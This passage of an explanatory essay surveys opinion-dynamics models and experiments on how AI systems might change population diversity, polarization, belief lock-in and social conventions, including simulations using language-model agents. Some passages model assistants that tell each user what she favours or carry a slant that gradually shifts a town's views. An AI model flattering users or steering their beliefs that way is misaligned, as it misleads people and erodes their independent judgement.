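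Mäs and Bischofberger (2015) found that personalizing social networks can increase or reduce polarization, depending on how the model assumes people update their opinions. Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, explain the difference by comparing two types of models. In reinforcement models, which include argument exchange and biased assimilation, people become more extreme by talking to those who agree with them, so personalization increases polarization. In rejection models, where people move away from views they dislike, personalization reduces polarization by keeping opponents apart. The most extreme people then hear mainly from others who are slightly less extreme, who gradually pull them back towards consensus.

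The effect of hearing from more people can reverse even within one rule. In *Polarization on Social Media*, Keijzer and colleagues simulated 50 people who each heard only from those with the most similar views. When people heard from only a few others, the distance between views at which repulsion began made little difference, and the clusters stayed fairly close together. When people could hear from about 80 per cent of the others, they reached consensus if repulsion began only at large distances and split into two extreme camps if it began at small ones. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2017 that showing people an article from the opposite perspective can deepen polarization, which the simulation supports only if people are easily repelled.

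The way a system personalizes also affects polarization. Dandekar and colleagues analyse recommenders for a user whose books are 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue. An algorithm that always recommends the best match for her whole collection offers her a red book practically every time, which polarizes even an unbiased user. One that picks a random book from her shelf and finds its closest match offers red 60 per cent of the time. This keeps the proportions of an unbiased user's collection the same, but if she is biased and accepts 60 per cent of red offers and 40 per cent of blue ones, 69 per cent of her new books are red. By the same logic, an assistant that always gives the answer its user is most likely to favour would exaggerate a slight leaning, while one that varied its answers in proportion to her views would not. In the simulations of *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social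 Networks*, personalization slightly but significantly increased polarization even among Bayesian users.

### Which predictions need repulsion

Several forecasts of AI-driven polarization hold even if people don't move away from views they dislike. Rival chatbots with fixed slants and separate customers can polarize people who only average the views they encounter. A chatbot that agrees with each user can polarize people if they have a little biased assimilation, and one that supplies arguments for each user's side can do so if users are willing to learn them. Even a shared, perfectly balanced AI can divide people if their bias is strong enough (b above 1).

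Other forecasts depend on people moving away from a source. One is that users will turn against a policy because an AI from the other side recommended it, which requires either repulsion based on group membership or a Bayesian belief that the AI is usually wrong. Another is that personalized assistants will reduce polarization by shielding people from opponents. These forecasts have weaker support because the two experiments in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* found no movement away from distant or disliked sources, and Keijzer and colleagues found only weak evidence of it, at very large disagreements. A developer who made an assistant more agreeable to avoid a backlash would be relying on the mechanism with weaker support, and would worsen polarization if people update through biased assimilation or argument exchange.

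## Models with a fixed population and models with newcomers

In a closed population where people update by averaging, an AI that states the mean view eventually removes all disagreement. In each round, every person moves a fraction w of the way to the mean, so each distance from the mean is multiplied by 1 − w, and the variance, which is the average squared distance, is multiplied by (1 − w)². With w = 0.2, 64 per cent of the variance is left after one round and about 1 per cent after ten. The rule creates no new differences. In a real town, though, some residents die or move away each year, and their replacements may never have heard the AI.

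### What turnover changes

Imagine a large town whose residents' views on closing streets have the same variance as those of Ana and her four neighbours, 0.080. After each round of averaging, a randomly chosen share d of the residents leaves, and an equal number of newcomers arrives with the original mean and variance. If V is the current retained diversity, then

- retained diversity after the next round = (1 − d) × (1 − w)² × V + d

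The first term is the contribution of the residents who stayed, and the second is that of the newcomers. In the long run V stops changing, which gives

- V = d / (1 − (1 − d)(1 − w)²)

With w = 0.2 and no turnover, V is 0. If 5 per cent of residents are new in each round, V is 0.05/(1 − 0.95 × 0.64), or 12.8 per cent. Total consensus therefore results from the closed population. Even with newcomers, the town still becomes much more uniform, as the standard deviation of its views falls from 0.28 to 0.10.

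Even with turnover, everyone who stays in the town long enough conforms. The town looks diverse only because it always contains people who haven't conformed yet. In the long run, people who have lived there for at least ten rounds make up 60 per cent of the population but contribute less than 0.1 of the 12.8 percentage points, while the latest newcomers alone contribute 5.

The result also depends on how much calendar time a round represents. If residents consult the AI weekly and 2 per cent of them are replaced each year, d is about 0.04 per cent and retained diversity is 0.1 per cent. A round could instead be the life of one AI version. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models AI systems as a population that reproduces, puts the current pace at 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation. At that pace, d is between 4 and 0.8 per cent, and retained diversity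 is between 10.4 and 2.3 per cent. A closed population is a good approximation when people consult the AI often and change their beliefs a lot each time.

Newcomers have a larger effect on where the average ends up. In the earlier example of an AI with a 5 per cent slant towards 1, everyone in a closed population of averagers ended up at 1. With 5 per cent turnover, the average settles at 0.58, because each group of newcomers pulls it back towards 0.5.

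### Newcomers who have already heard the AI

The formula assumes that newcomers form their views independently of the town and its AI. *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* (2020) explicitly makes the same assumption, drawing each newcomer's value from the same distribution as the original population's. The assumption would not hold for a teenager who joins the debate after years of asking the same chatbot for homework help.

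Suppose that a share h of the newcomers' variance is inherited, meaning that it matches the town's variance at the start of the round, and that the rest is original. The long-run formula becomes

- V = (1 − h) × d / (1 − (1 − d)(1 − w)² − h × d)

| Share of residents replaced each round | Newcomers' variance all original | Half original, half inherited | All inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
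| 1% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 0% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 25.8% | 0% |

If newcomers inherit all their variance, turnover slows the loss of diversity but does not stop it unless everyone is replaced in every round. At 5 per cent turnover, diversity falls by 34 per cent a round, compared with 36 per cent without turnover.

Inheritance also makes anchored averaging less effective at preserving diversity. In the test case, anchors preserved 64 per cent of the original variance. But if each new generation fully replaces the last and takes its final views as anchors, each keeps only 64 per cent of the variance it inherits. That leaves 41 per cent after two generations and about 1 per cent after ten. Under this rule, a population with newcomers can end up less diverse than one whose members are never replaced.

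A survey of diversity might not show that newcomers had absorbed the AI's slant. If newcomers' views have the original spread but are centred on the town's current average, the slanted AI keeps raising that average and nothing lowers it. The variance would stay at 12.8 per cent of its original value until views started to bunch up at the end of the scale.

One experiment suggests that real newcomers can inherit a machine's influence, and that this influence can outlast the people who first met the machine. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) compared all-human populations with populations that had an early contribution from a machine, over successive generations of participants. The populations with the machine contribution still earned higher rewards in generation 4. Participants had a reason to keep the machine's contribution because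 it was useful in that task, so an arbitrary slant might fade sooner.

### Consensus and camps in open populations

Before anyone applied open-population models to AI, physicists and engineers used them mostly to study people who influence each other directly. *Birth and Death in a Continuous Opinion Dynamics Model. The consensus case* (Carletti, Fanelli and colleagues, 2008) simulates 100 people who meet in pairs and compromise if they trust each other enough. Trust grows between people with similar opinions and shrinks otherwise. After every T meetings, M randomly chosen people leave, and newcomers with random opinions between 0 and 1 replace them.

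Everyone in these simulations agreed on 0.5 unless there was turnover, which kept opinions spread around 0.5. The paper's formula for the spread is the turnover formula above, with d = M/100 and w equal to T divided by the time a closed group needs to reach consensus. Carletti and colleagues chose that consensus time to fit the simulations, so the formula's match to the results is weaker evidence than it looks. A version without trust gave a stronger test, because they measured the speed of convergence separately and the prediction still agreed closely with the simulations.

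Trust slowed consensus. The fitted time was 1,470 meetings when trust played no role and 8,030 when people required a high level of it. If two people are replaced every 400 meetings, the formula gives a retained diversity of about 4 per cent in the first case and 17 per cent in the second.

They also started all 100 people at 0.1. A closed group would have stayed there, but newcomers moved the average to 0.5. Each replacement removes a fraction M/100 of the remaining distance, so at 5 per cent, half the distance is gone after about fourteen replacements. Persuasion contributes almost nothing to this shift, because compromises between pairs don't change the average.

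Hendrickx and Martin (2017), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, derived exact results for a simpler model in which any two people who meet adopt the midpoint of their views. Among n people, each meeting multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so a closed group reaches consensus. If each event is either a newcomer replacing a member, with probability p, or a meeting, the variance in a large population settles at p times the variance among newcomers, or 5 per cent of it when there is one replacement for every 19 meetings.

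Their results for growing populations, in which nobody leaves, are less obvious. If the arrival rate rises in proportion to the population, the retained share is again p. If people arrive at a constant rate while the number of meetings grows with the population, diversity eventually disappears, even though newcomers remain as different from the rest as ever. The order of arrivals and meetings also matters. With five meetings per arrival, a growing population retains 17 per cent of the variance, but less than 1 per cent would remain if everyone had been present from the start and held the same total number of meetings.

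Under bounded confidence, turnover can preserve separate camps as well as a general spread of opinion. In Grauwin and Jensen's *Opinion groups formation and dynamics* (2012), people occasionally compromise with someone beyond their confidence limit. In a closed population this eventually merges the camps, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the distance between them. With the "temperature" in their formula set to 0.1, two camps twice the confidence limit apart need about 22,000 rounds to merge, and camps three times the limit apart need nearly 500 million.

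Newcomers with random opinions can counteract this merging. In one set of simulations, each person was replaced about once in 1,000 rounds, and for some levels of cross-camp contact the camps lasted far longer than their typical members. The number of camps depends on how quickly people are replaced relative to how quickly camps merge. Two camps persist if replacement is faster than two camps merge into one but slower than three merge into two. With very rapid turnover, no camps form because people leave before they can converge. Stable camps in a survey are therefore not proof that their members are stubborn.

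All three models remove people at random. *A Bounded Confidence Approach to Understanding User Participation in Peer Production Systems* (Ciampaglia, 2011) instead modelled a wiki whose editors leave sooner if they rarely work on pages close to their own style. Editors who found no agreement stayed for at most a day on average, and those who always found it stayed for between ten and a hundred days. Editors left almost immediately when the confidence limit was small, but when it was large, some left quickly and others stayed for a long time.

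Turnover preserves less diversity when the people who leave are recent arrivals. If the people who leave the town with 5 per cent turnover are always the previous round's newcomers, the long-standing residents converge completely, and retained diversity is 5 per cent instead of 12.8 per cent.

### Generations that inherit a narrower range of knowledge

In Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, newcomers make the loss of diversity worse. The model has 25 people who want to contribute to public knowledge. The truth is a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In every round, each person chooses between three options:

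- pay the full price for a sample from the whole distribution, which represents traditional research
- pay less for a sample from an AI, which by default omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre
- buy nothing

Public knowledge is a smoothed estimate based on the 100 most recent samples. A person earns more the further her sample moves this estimate towards the truth, so rare ideas gain value as they become scarcer. She can't tell in advance what a sample will be worth, so she relies on what each kind of sample earned in earlier rounds.

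By default, a new generation arrives every ten rounds and assumes that existing public knowledge covers everything there is to know. Its members search only within that range, and the AI's cut-offs move inwards to match. Peterson measured the result by the Hellinger distance between public knowledge and the truth, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as traditional ones, 0.22 when they were 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. The paper describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but its distances imply 4.4 times.

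The loss accumulates because the model assumes successive generations. Without them, the AI thins out the tails and the damage then stays constant. Suppose that everyone relies on the AI and that the truth is a normal distribution. Cutting it off at 0.75 standard deviations on either side of the mean leaves 17 per cent of the variance. If the next generation takes this narrower range for a complete normal distribution and its AI cuts that off in the same way, 3 per cent of the original variance is left.

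In Peterson's simulations, some people kept paying for traditional research, which limited the decline. Collapse was milder when people learned quickly what each kind of sample was worth, and the AI did little harm if it omitted only ideas more than two standard deviations from the centre. Results after 100 rounds were similar whether generations changed every three rounds or every twenty. This suggests that most of the damage comes from the first few generations, which fits poorly with a collapse that keeps getting worse.

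The model's newcomers have no access to anything their predecessors neglected. A student who found an old book in a library would be sampling from outside the inherited range, and a few such students could restore part of the tails. Peterson justifies this restriction on the grounds that newcomers may take an idea's absence as a sign that earlier people looked into it and found it worthless. He also suggests that the generations could be read as layers of AI processing, such as an AI summary of an article that another AI wrote from AI-edited sources. On that reading, the narrowing could happen quickly and would not depend on new people being born.

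### New people, new evidence and changes of mind

A population can gain new people, receive new evidence, or have existing members who spontaneously change their minds. Each affects lock-in differently, and the effect also depends on whether the question is about facts or values.

New people can undo lock-in about values if they form their own values independently of the AI, but independence alone is not enough to correct errors about facts. In the simulation that began with everyone at 0.1, newcomers moved the average to 0.5 because 0.5 was the average of their random opinions. If 0.1 had been the correct answer to a factual question, the newcomers would have made the population's average belief less accurate.

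Newcomers who bring accurate observations may fail to correct an AI that double-counts evidence. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, users get most of their certainty from the AI's latest report, so a newcomer acquires that certainty in a single conversation. Suppose that in each round 5 per cent of users are newcomers who report their own observations before they consult the AI. This multiplies k, the factor by which the feedback loop amplifies certainty, by 0.95. In the example with k = 5, k falls to 4.75, but lock-in ends only when k is below 1. The false belief can persist after everyone who originally held it has left, because newcomers acquire it from the AI.

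New evidence can correct a factual error, but somebody has to collect it. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) studies this problem by combining population turnover with an AI feedback loop. It simulates 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. People can investigate for themselves, which succeeds about 63 per cent of the time after a penalty for investigating, or they can copy another person or the AI without a penalty. The AI is trained on the whole population, so the success rate of copying it equals the population's average success rate in the previous step. People who know the best behaviour have a 93 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 85 per cent for those who don't, and newcomers inherit the survivors' way of learning.

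The population's average level of adaptation was about 0.58 whether or not the AI was available. While most people investigate, copying is reliable and takes less effort, so copiers multiply. Fewer people then notice when the world changes, and copying becomes less reliable until it is no better than investigating. Alan Rogers found the same result in 1988 for people who copy one another. Turnover doesn't solve the problem, because newcomers arrive with a way of learning but no knowledge of the world. If everyone copied, nobody would discover the new best behaviour after the first change.

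Two changes to the model raise the level. According to the summary of the later version of this work in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), the paradox disappears if people can investigate for themselves after copying the AI has failed. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) modelled people with access to three AIs, one trained on those who investigated, one on those who copied, and one on everyone. With three AIs the level was 0.578, no better than with none, but a procedure for choosing which source to use raised it considerably.

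In the knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the supply of evidence also depends on people's effort. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this model assumes AI can't create general knowledge, an assumption it considers increasingly hard to defend. An AI that only summarised residents' opinions would add no new evidence, but one that ran its own traffic counts would, so a population that only copied it could still correct a mistake.

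Evidence can change a value judgement only if the judgement rests on a factual belief. If Ana opposes closing streets because she expects the shops to lose money, she might change her mind after seeing sales figures from a trial closure. If she instead thinks that people have a right to drive where they like, the figures are irrelevant, and more data would not end lock-in on that view.

Spontaneous changes of mind can have the same effect as new people. Grauwin and Jensen point out that the same step in their model can represent a death followed by a birth or one person adopting a random new opinion. Such changes can therefore reopen a question of values even in a fixed population, provided that the new opinions don't come from the AI. On a factual question, someone who changes her mind at random will probably be wrong. Her dissent helps only if she then gathers evidence and other people,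 or the AI, give that evidence the weight it deserves.

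## Unequal susceptibility and committed minorities

Most of the calculations so far assumed that everyone gives the AI's opinion the same weight. But people differ in susceptibility, meaning how far a given message shifts their beliefs. A model that replaces them with one average person can get the outcome badly wrong.

Suppose the residents of a large town update by averaging, and an AI states their mean view in each round. If everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.2, diversity vanishes. Suppose instead that half the residents give it a weight of 0.4, the other half ignore it, and both halves start with the same mean and spread. The average weight is still 0.2, but only the first half converges on the mean, so 50 per cent of the variance remains. If one resident in five adopts the AI's view outright and the rest ignore it, the average weight is again 0.2, but 80 per cent of the variance remains.

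In this model, giving everyone the average susceptibility always underestimates how much diversity is retained, provided that susceptibility is unrelated to people's starting views. After t rounds, someone who gives the AI a weight w has kept a fraction (1 − w)^t of their distance from the mean, and retained diversity is the average of the squares of these fractions. Spreading the weights around the same average raises that figure, because the variance gained from people who move more slowly than average exceeds the variance lost from people who move faster.

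An experiment with a single message could not distinguish the uniform town from the half-and-half town, because in both the first message cuts the average gap between a resident and the AI to 80 per cent of its original size. If the AI repeats the same position, the average gap after the second message is 64 per cent in the uniform town and 68 per cent in the mixed one. After the tenth, it is 11 per cent in the uniform town and 50 per cent in the mixed one. A researcher who looked only at the averages might still mistake the mixed town for one with anchored residents, because in both the average gap stops shrinking before it closes. Tracking individuals would distinguish these two towns, since anchored residents all stop partway, while half of the mixed town moves all the way to the AI's position.

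Long-run forecasts also depend on whether the lowest weights are exactly zero. If the resistant half gives the AI a weight of 0.01 and the other half 0.39, 41 per cent of the variance remains after ten rounds, close to the 50 per cent that would remain if the resistant half gave it zero weight. After a hundred rounds 7 per cent remains, and eventually the variance disappears. No experiment could measure a weight precisely enough to distinguish 0.01 from zero.

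### Who the stubborn people are

A forecast also depends on which people are stubborn, not just on the distribution of susceptibility. In every row of the table, two of the five townspeople ignore the AI and the other three give it a weight of one third, so the average weight is always 0.2.

| Who ignores the AI | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eli at the end | Final mean | Retained diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
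| Nobody (all give it 0.2) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Ana and Eli | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Ben and Dev | 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Ana and Ben | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 5% |

The second row matches the result of bounded confidence in the original test case, so researchers could not tell from a survey of final views whether people were ignoring distant messages or extremists were ignoring all messages. In the last row, the two stubborn people both want few streets closed, and the others' average view falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The AI has no slant and only states the mean. But the mean falls each time the others move towards it, until it reaches the average view of the two stubborn people.

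Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2024), in *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds*, studied the same effect on real networks. They used anchored averaging with a separate resistance for each person, then looked for a small set of "stooges" whose resistance they could set to zero or one. They measured the average squared distance between people's final views and the mean of everyone's original views. On a Twitter network discussing the war in Ukraine, changing the resistance of 50 stooges could roughly triple this distance or halve it, without changing anyone's original opinion. These figures are extremes, because an algorithm chose the stooges for their effect.

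### Thresholds

Some choices are binary. A resident either drives into the town centre or leaves the car at home, and she may want to see what others do first. Threshold models describe her by the number or share of other people who must switch before she does.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the best-known example in 1978. A hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, each being the number of others who must act before that person joins in. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and so on until all hundred have joined. If the threshold of 1 is changed to 2, the process stops after one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, so the two crowds would look practically identical in a survey.

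An AI could affect such a process just by telling people how many others have joined. If it mistakenly reported two participants instead of one in the second crowd, the two people with threshold 2 would join, the true number would rise to three, and everyone else would follow. In the first crowd, an AI that always reported one participant too few would stop the process at the start. Under averaging, an error of one person in a hundred would hardly matter.

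Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested a threshold model on 1,020 participants in 54 artificial societies, most of them with 20 members. In each period, participants met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first, so it became the norm. Over time, one participant after another began to earn more from green. Two people who chose different colours both paid a penalty, and the penalty was larger for those whose choice was rarer, so the first people to switch paid the most. The model gives each person this threshold:

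- share of others who must have switched = 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + e) × b/p

Here b is her benefit from choosing the colour she prefers, p is the maximum penalty, and e is how many rounds sooner she thinks the change would happen if she switched. For someone who expects to make no difference (e = 0), the formula gives what Andreoni and colleagues call the society's tipping threshold. If the benefit is 40 per cent of the maximum penalty, that threshold is 30 per cent.

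The model predicts that societies with a tipping threshold below about 35 per cent will abandon blue and that those well above it will not, because the threshold affects how many people are willing to switch first. If e has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the main version of the prediction, nearly a third of people would switch without waiting for others when the threshold is 30 per cent. At 43 per cent, almost nobody would, and the society keeps blue even after every member has come to prefer green. The predictions were right in 96 per cent of the societies. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and the harmful norm persisted. Policies that gave people a common understanding of the benefits made change more likely. An AI that accurately reported what others privately preferred might have a similar effect.

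Differences between people can also remove the tipping point. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The Promise and the Peril of Using Social Influence to Reverse Harmful Traditions*, modelled campaigns against female genital cutting. Families have a reason to do what other families do, because the choice affects whom their children can marry. If all families had the same threshold, meaning the share of others who must abandon cutting before they do, a campaign could stop after persuading slightly more than that share, and the rest would follow. If thresholds vary, the rest may never follow, even if every family would follow a large enough majority.

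Suppose that 30 per cent of a town's residents leave the car at home whatever others do, and 30 per cent always drive. The remaining 40 per cent leave it at home once enough others do, with thresholds spread evenly from nobody to everybody. Wherever the town starts, it ends with half its residents leaving the car at home. If a campaign persuades a third of the committed drivers, or 10 per cent of the town, to leave the car at home whatever others do, the share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. For every three drivers the campaign converts, two other residents also switch, so the effect spreads without setting off a cascade.

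In simulations by Efferson and colleagues, campaigns that recruited the most willing families produced the fewest followers, because those families were the most likely to follow anyway. Recruiting families at random did better, and recruiting the most resistant families did best. But people's thresholds before the campaign mattered much more than the choice of target. The most resistant families are also hard to recruit, and a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities found that the people most in favour of cutting responded least. A chatbot that persuades its most willing users first is like a campaign aimed at willing families, so its early success would be weak evidence of how far the change will spread.

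### Minorities that never update

A committed minority is a group that keeps stating one position and never updates. Under plain averaging, a minority of any size eventually brings everyone else to its position, for the same reason that an AI that never updates does. This result does not hold in models of conventions.

Suppose that everyone in town calls the car-free area "the Precinct", except for a committed minority who always say "the Quarter". Either name would do, as long as people understand each other. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, modelled this situation with a naming game, in which each person uses one name or both:

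1. A randomly chosen speaker says a name she uses, picking at random if she uses both.
2. If the listener doesn't use that name, she adds it to her own.
3. If she already uses it, both of them drop the other name.

Committed people speak and listen like everyone else but never change the name they use. A single conversation with one of them doesn't convert anyone. A resident who has just picked up "the Quarter" still uses "the Precinct" too, and she drops the new name if the next speaker says the old one. She converts only if a second person says "the Quarter" first, which is rare when the committed minority is small.

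In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, the critical share of committed members is 9.8 per cent. Just below it, about 65 per cent of the population still uses only the old name, while just above it everyone ends up with the new one. A finite group always switches eventually, because a run of lucky meetings will let even a small committed minority convert everyone else. But below the critical share, the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the population, so a large town would practically never switch. Above it, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the population's size.

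Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, ran a similar game with people. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, and they saw only their partner's choice. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates joined and always typed the same alternative. The experimenters paired the groups so that this committed minority made up less than 25 per cent of one group in each pair and at least 25 per cent of the other.

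All five smaller minorities failed, the largest at 21 per cent of its group, and on average only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. The five larger minorities, the smallest at 25 per cent, each won over most of their group. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes the confederates as computer bots, a term that Centola and colleagues do not use. Participants saw only typed names, so they could not have told a program from a person.

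Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people with language models, in groups of 24 or 48 copies of the same model. The agents chose between two letters, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and remembered their last three or five rounds. The committed share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. One model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, abandoned the weaker of the two letters without any committed agents.

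Tests of single agents did not predict this. Without any memory, an agent of that model chose the letter M 50.8 per cent of the time and Q the rest, which is statistically neutral. The preference came from how agents reacted to experience. After saying M and hearing Q, then saying Q and hearing M, an agent chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in 45 per cent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have other preferences. A developer could look for those preferences only by running groups of agents.

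### Why the critical share varies

Centola and colleagues explain their result with a model in which each person uses whichever name has worked best in the meetings she remembers. Suppose a quarter of the group is committed to a new name and nobody else has switched yet. A person who remembers three meetings has a 16 per cent chance of having heard mostly the new name. For someone who remembers twelve, the chance is 1.4 per cent, and it falls to 0.07 per cent if only 15 per cent of the group is committed. The more meetings people remember, the larger the committed minority must be to tip the group. The participants behaved as if they remembered 9 to 13 meetings. For a large population with a memory of 12 meetings, the model predicts a tipping point of 24.3 per cent.

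Small changes to the naming game also move the threshold. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), only the listener updates after a conversation, and the threshold falls from about 10 to 7 per cent. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds between 10 and 40 per cent when people differ in how committed they are. According to *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015), a smaller minority is enough if the rest of the population holds many different opinions.

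The threshold also depends on the network. Xie and colleagues found that it was slightly lower when each person had only a few contacts, though consensus took longer when the committed minority exceeded it. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) models people who talk in groups and sometimes fail to agree even when agreement is possible. In one simulation on a real social network of 327 people, a single committed person, 0.3 per cent of the population, overturned the norm. The share needed in the basic game is about thirty times larger.

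So neither 10 nor 25 per cent is a fixed threshold for human societies, and Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25 per cent to be universal. The prediction that some threshold exists is more robust. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two parameters to the naming game and still found a threshold across the resulting family of models.

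In all these games, the new convention is as good as the old one, which favours the minority. Efferson and colleagues object that when a tradition matters to people, they usually rank the alternatives, and rank them differently from one another. Centola and colleagues extended their model by giving people a bias towards the established name, and this raised the critical share only slightly. But everyone in that extension had the same bias, so it does not address disagreement over which alternative is better. The results apply better to an AI that spreads a word or a polite phrase than to one that promotes a view on abortion.

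### Many copies of one AI

An experiment cited by Han and colleagues suggests that simple programs can change how human groups behave. A few bots that acted partly at random helped people coordinate on a network, but the experiment did not test whether bots can replace an established convention. Ashery and colleagues studied groups that contained no people and left groups mixing people and AI to later work.

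A minority made of copies of one AI system would differ from a human one in how often people meet it, how closely its members agree, and how long it lasts. The tipping models treat each meeting alike, so a minority's influence depends on its share of conversations rather than its share of the population. If 2 per cent of the accounts on a forum belong to AI agents and each posts 17 times as often as a person, they write 26 per cent of the posts. A chatbot that takes part in a quarter of everyone's conversations has about the same share without being a member of the group. This comparison probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because participants in the naming experiment lost money whenever they and their partner used different names, whereas a chatbot still understands a user who says "the Precinct".

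Human minorities often split over what they want. If 25 per cent of a town rejects the old name but half of them say "the Quarter" and half say "the Lanes", neither group reaches the critical share. Copies of one chatbot are more likely to agree. Han and colleagues criticise existing models for treating artificial agents as independent when one company may own many of them. Two rival chatbots with different preferred names would split the minority again.

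The timing of conversations can matter as much as their number. The 1.4 per cent chance above assumes that meetings with the committed minority are scattered at random. Someone who uses a chatbot for days at a stretch and then not for weeks could also have 25 per cent of her conversations with it. But during each long stretch, almost all of her last twelve conversations would be with the chatbot, so for about a quarter of the time she would remember mostly the new name.

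Unlike human campaigners, a deployed model doesn't tire or give in to its neighbours. In a large population, that persistence helps little below the critical share, because the new name would take so long to win. Above it, the AI needs to persist only until the new name is more common than the old one. In the naming game of Xie and colleagues, the more common name still wins if the committed speakers then disappear. Whether such a temporary influence lasts depends on the updating rule. Under plain averaging, people would stay near where they were when the AI stopped, and under anchored averaging they would return to where they would have been without it.

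A developer can also end the AI's commitment unintentionally. If the next version is trained on residents' posts while most residents still write "the Precinct", it will probably use that name too, and all the copies will switch to it on the same day.

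## Simulations that use language models in place of people

In the models described so far, a researcher wrote down the updating rule. Some researchers instead prompt a language model to play a person with a given view, show it what others have written, and ask it to restate its view. After many rounds, they convert the statements into numbers to see where the group's views ended up. These agents still follow an updating rule, but it is implicit in the language model and the wording of the prompt, so researchers have to infer it from what the agents do.

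### A balanced group that ends at an extreme

Qiu and colleagues ran such a simulation to accompany their lock-in theorem. They gave 100 agents opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to dispute it. One of the four topics was whether people will remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals because she didn't retire after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, every agent consulted an "authority" and then restated its belief in fewer than ten words. The prompt described the authority as an expert and specified how much each agent should trust it, but the authority got its beliefs from the agents. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both the agents and the authority, and a larger model, GPT-4.1, placed each statement on a scale from 0 to 1.

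On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, their mean view started close to 0.5 and ended around 0.9. The agents converged on an extreme across eight runs, which varied in topic and starting distribution.

Simple averaging can't produce this result, because agents who average their beliefs with the group's mean leave that mean unchanged, here at about 0.5. So either the authority stated something other than the mean, or the agents didn't simply average. The prompts and transcripts in the paper's appendix suggest both.

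The prompt instructed the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs. In the transcripts, it received five beliefs at a time and answered each agent separately. Suppose it repeated the majority view among five randomly chosen agents, and the listener adopted this view outright. If 55 of the 100 agents start at 0.9 and the other 45 at 0.1, about 59 will be at 0.9 after one round, 67 after two, 80 after three, 94 after four and nearly all after five. In an evenly split group, chance would determine which belief took over.

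The agents' prompt included instructions not to call the question complex and to take an unambiguous stance, which discourages positions in the middle. In one exchange, an agent initially believed that Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride. The authority replied that her decision to stay reflected resilience and dedication. Although the agent had only "slightly elevated" trust in the authority, it concluded that her resilience justified staying, whereas an agent that averaged the two views would have ended up somewhere between them.

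Another exchange appears to contain a technical fault. The authority called the decision a complex balance, but the agent received its own earlier view, that the decision was selfish, as the authority's belief, probably because the authority's reply was missing a quotation mark. The agent took the message as confirmation and moved on to the broader claim that Ginsburg had failed her ideals. If the agent had updated by averaging, its view would not have changed, because the view it received matched its own.

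A slight slant in the authority's language could also explain the drift. If agents average with a step of 0.2 and the authority shifts the group's mean 4 per cent of the way towards 1 before stating it, the mean moves from 0.5 to 0.9 in 200 rounds, the length of the Ginsburg run. In the first round, this slant moves the average agent by 0.004. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same topic twice, with mirror-image starting distributions. A slant would move the group to the same side both times, whereas a majority rule would move it to whichever side started with more agents.

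The simulation shows a loss of diversity, but it doesn't test resistance to evidence, which lock-in also requires. Qiu and colleagues say they would like future simulations to present agents with new evidence as well as the authority's view. The simulation also doesn't test their theorem, because its agents don't measure anything and the theorem concerns people who keep measuring an unknown quantity.

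### Fitting a rule to the agents' conversations

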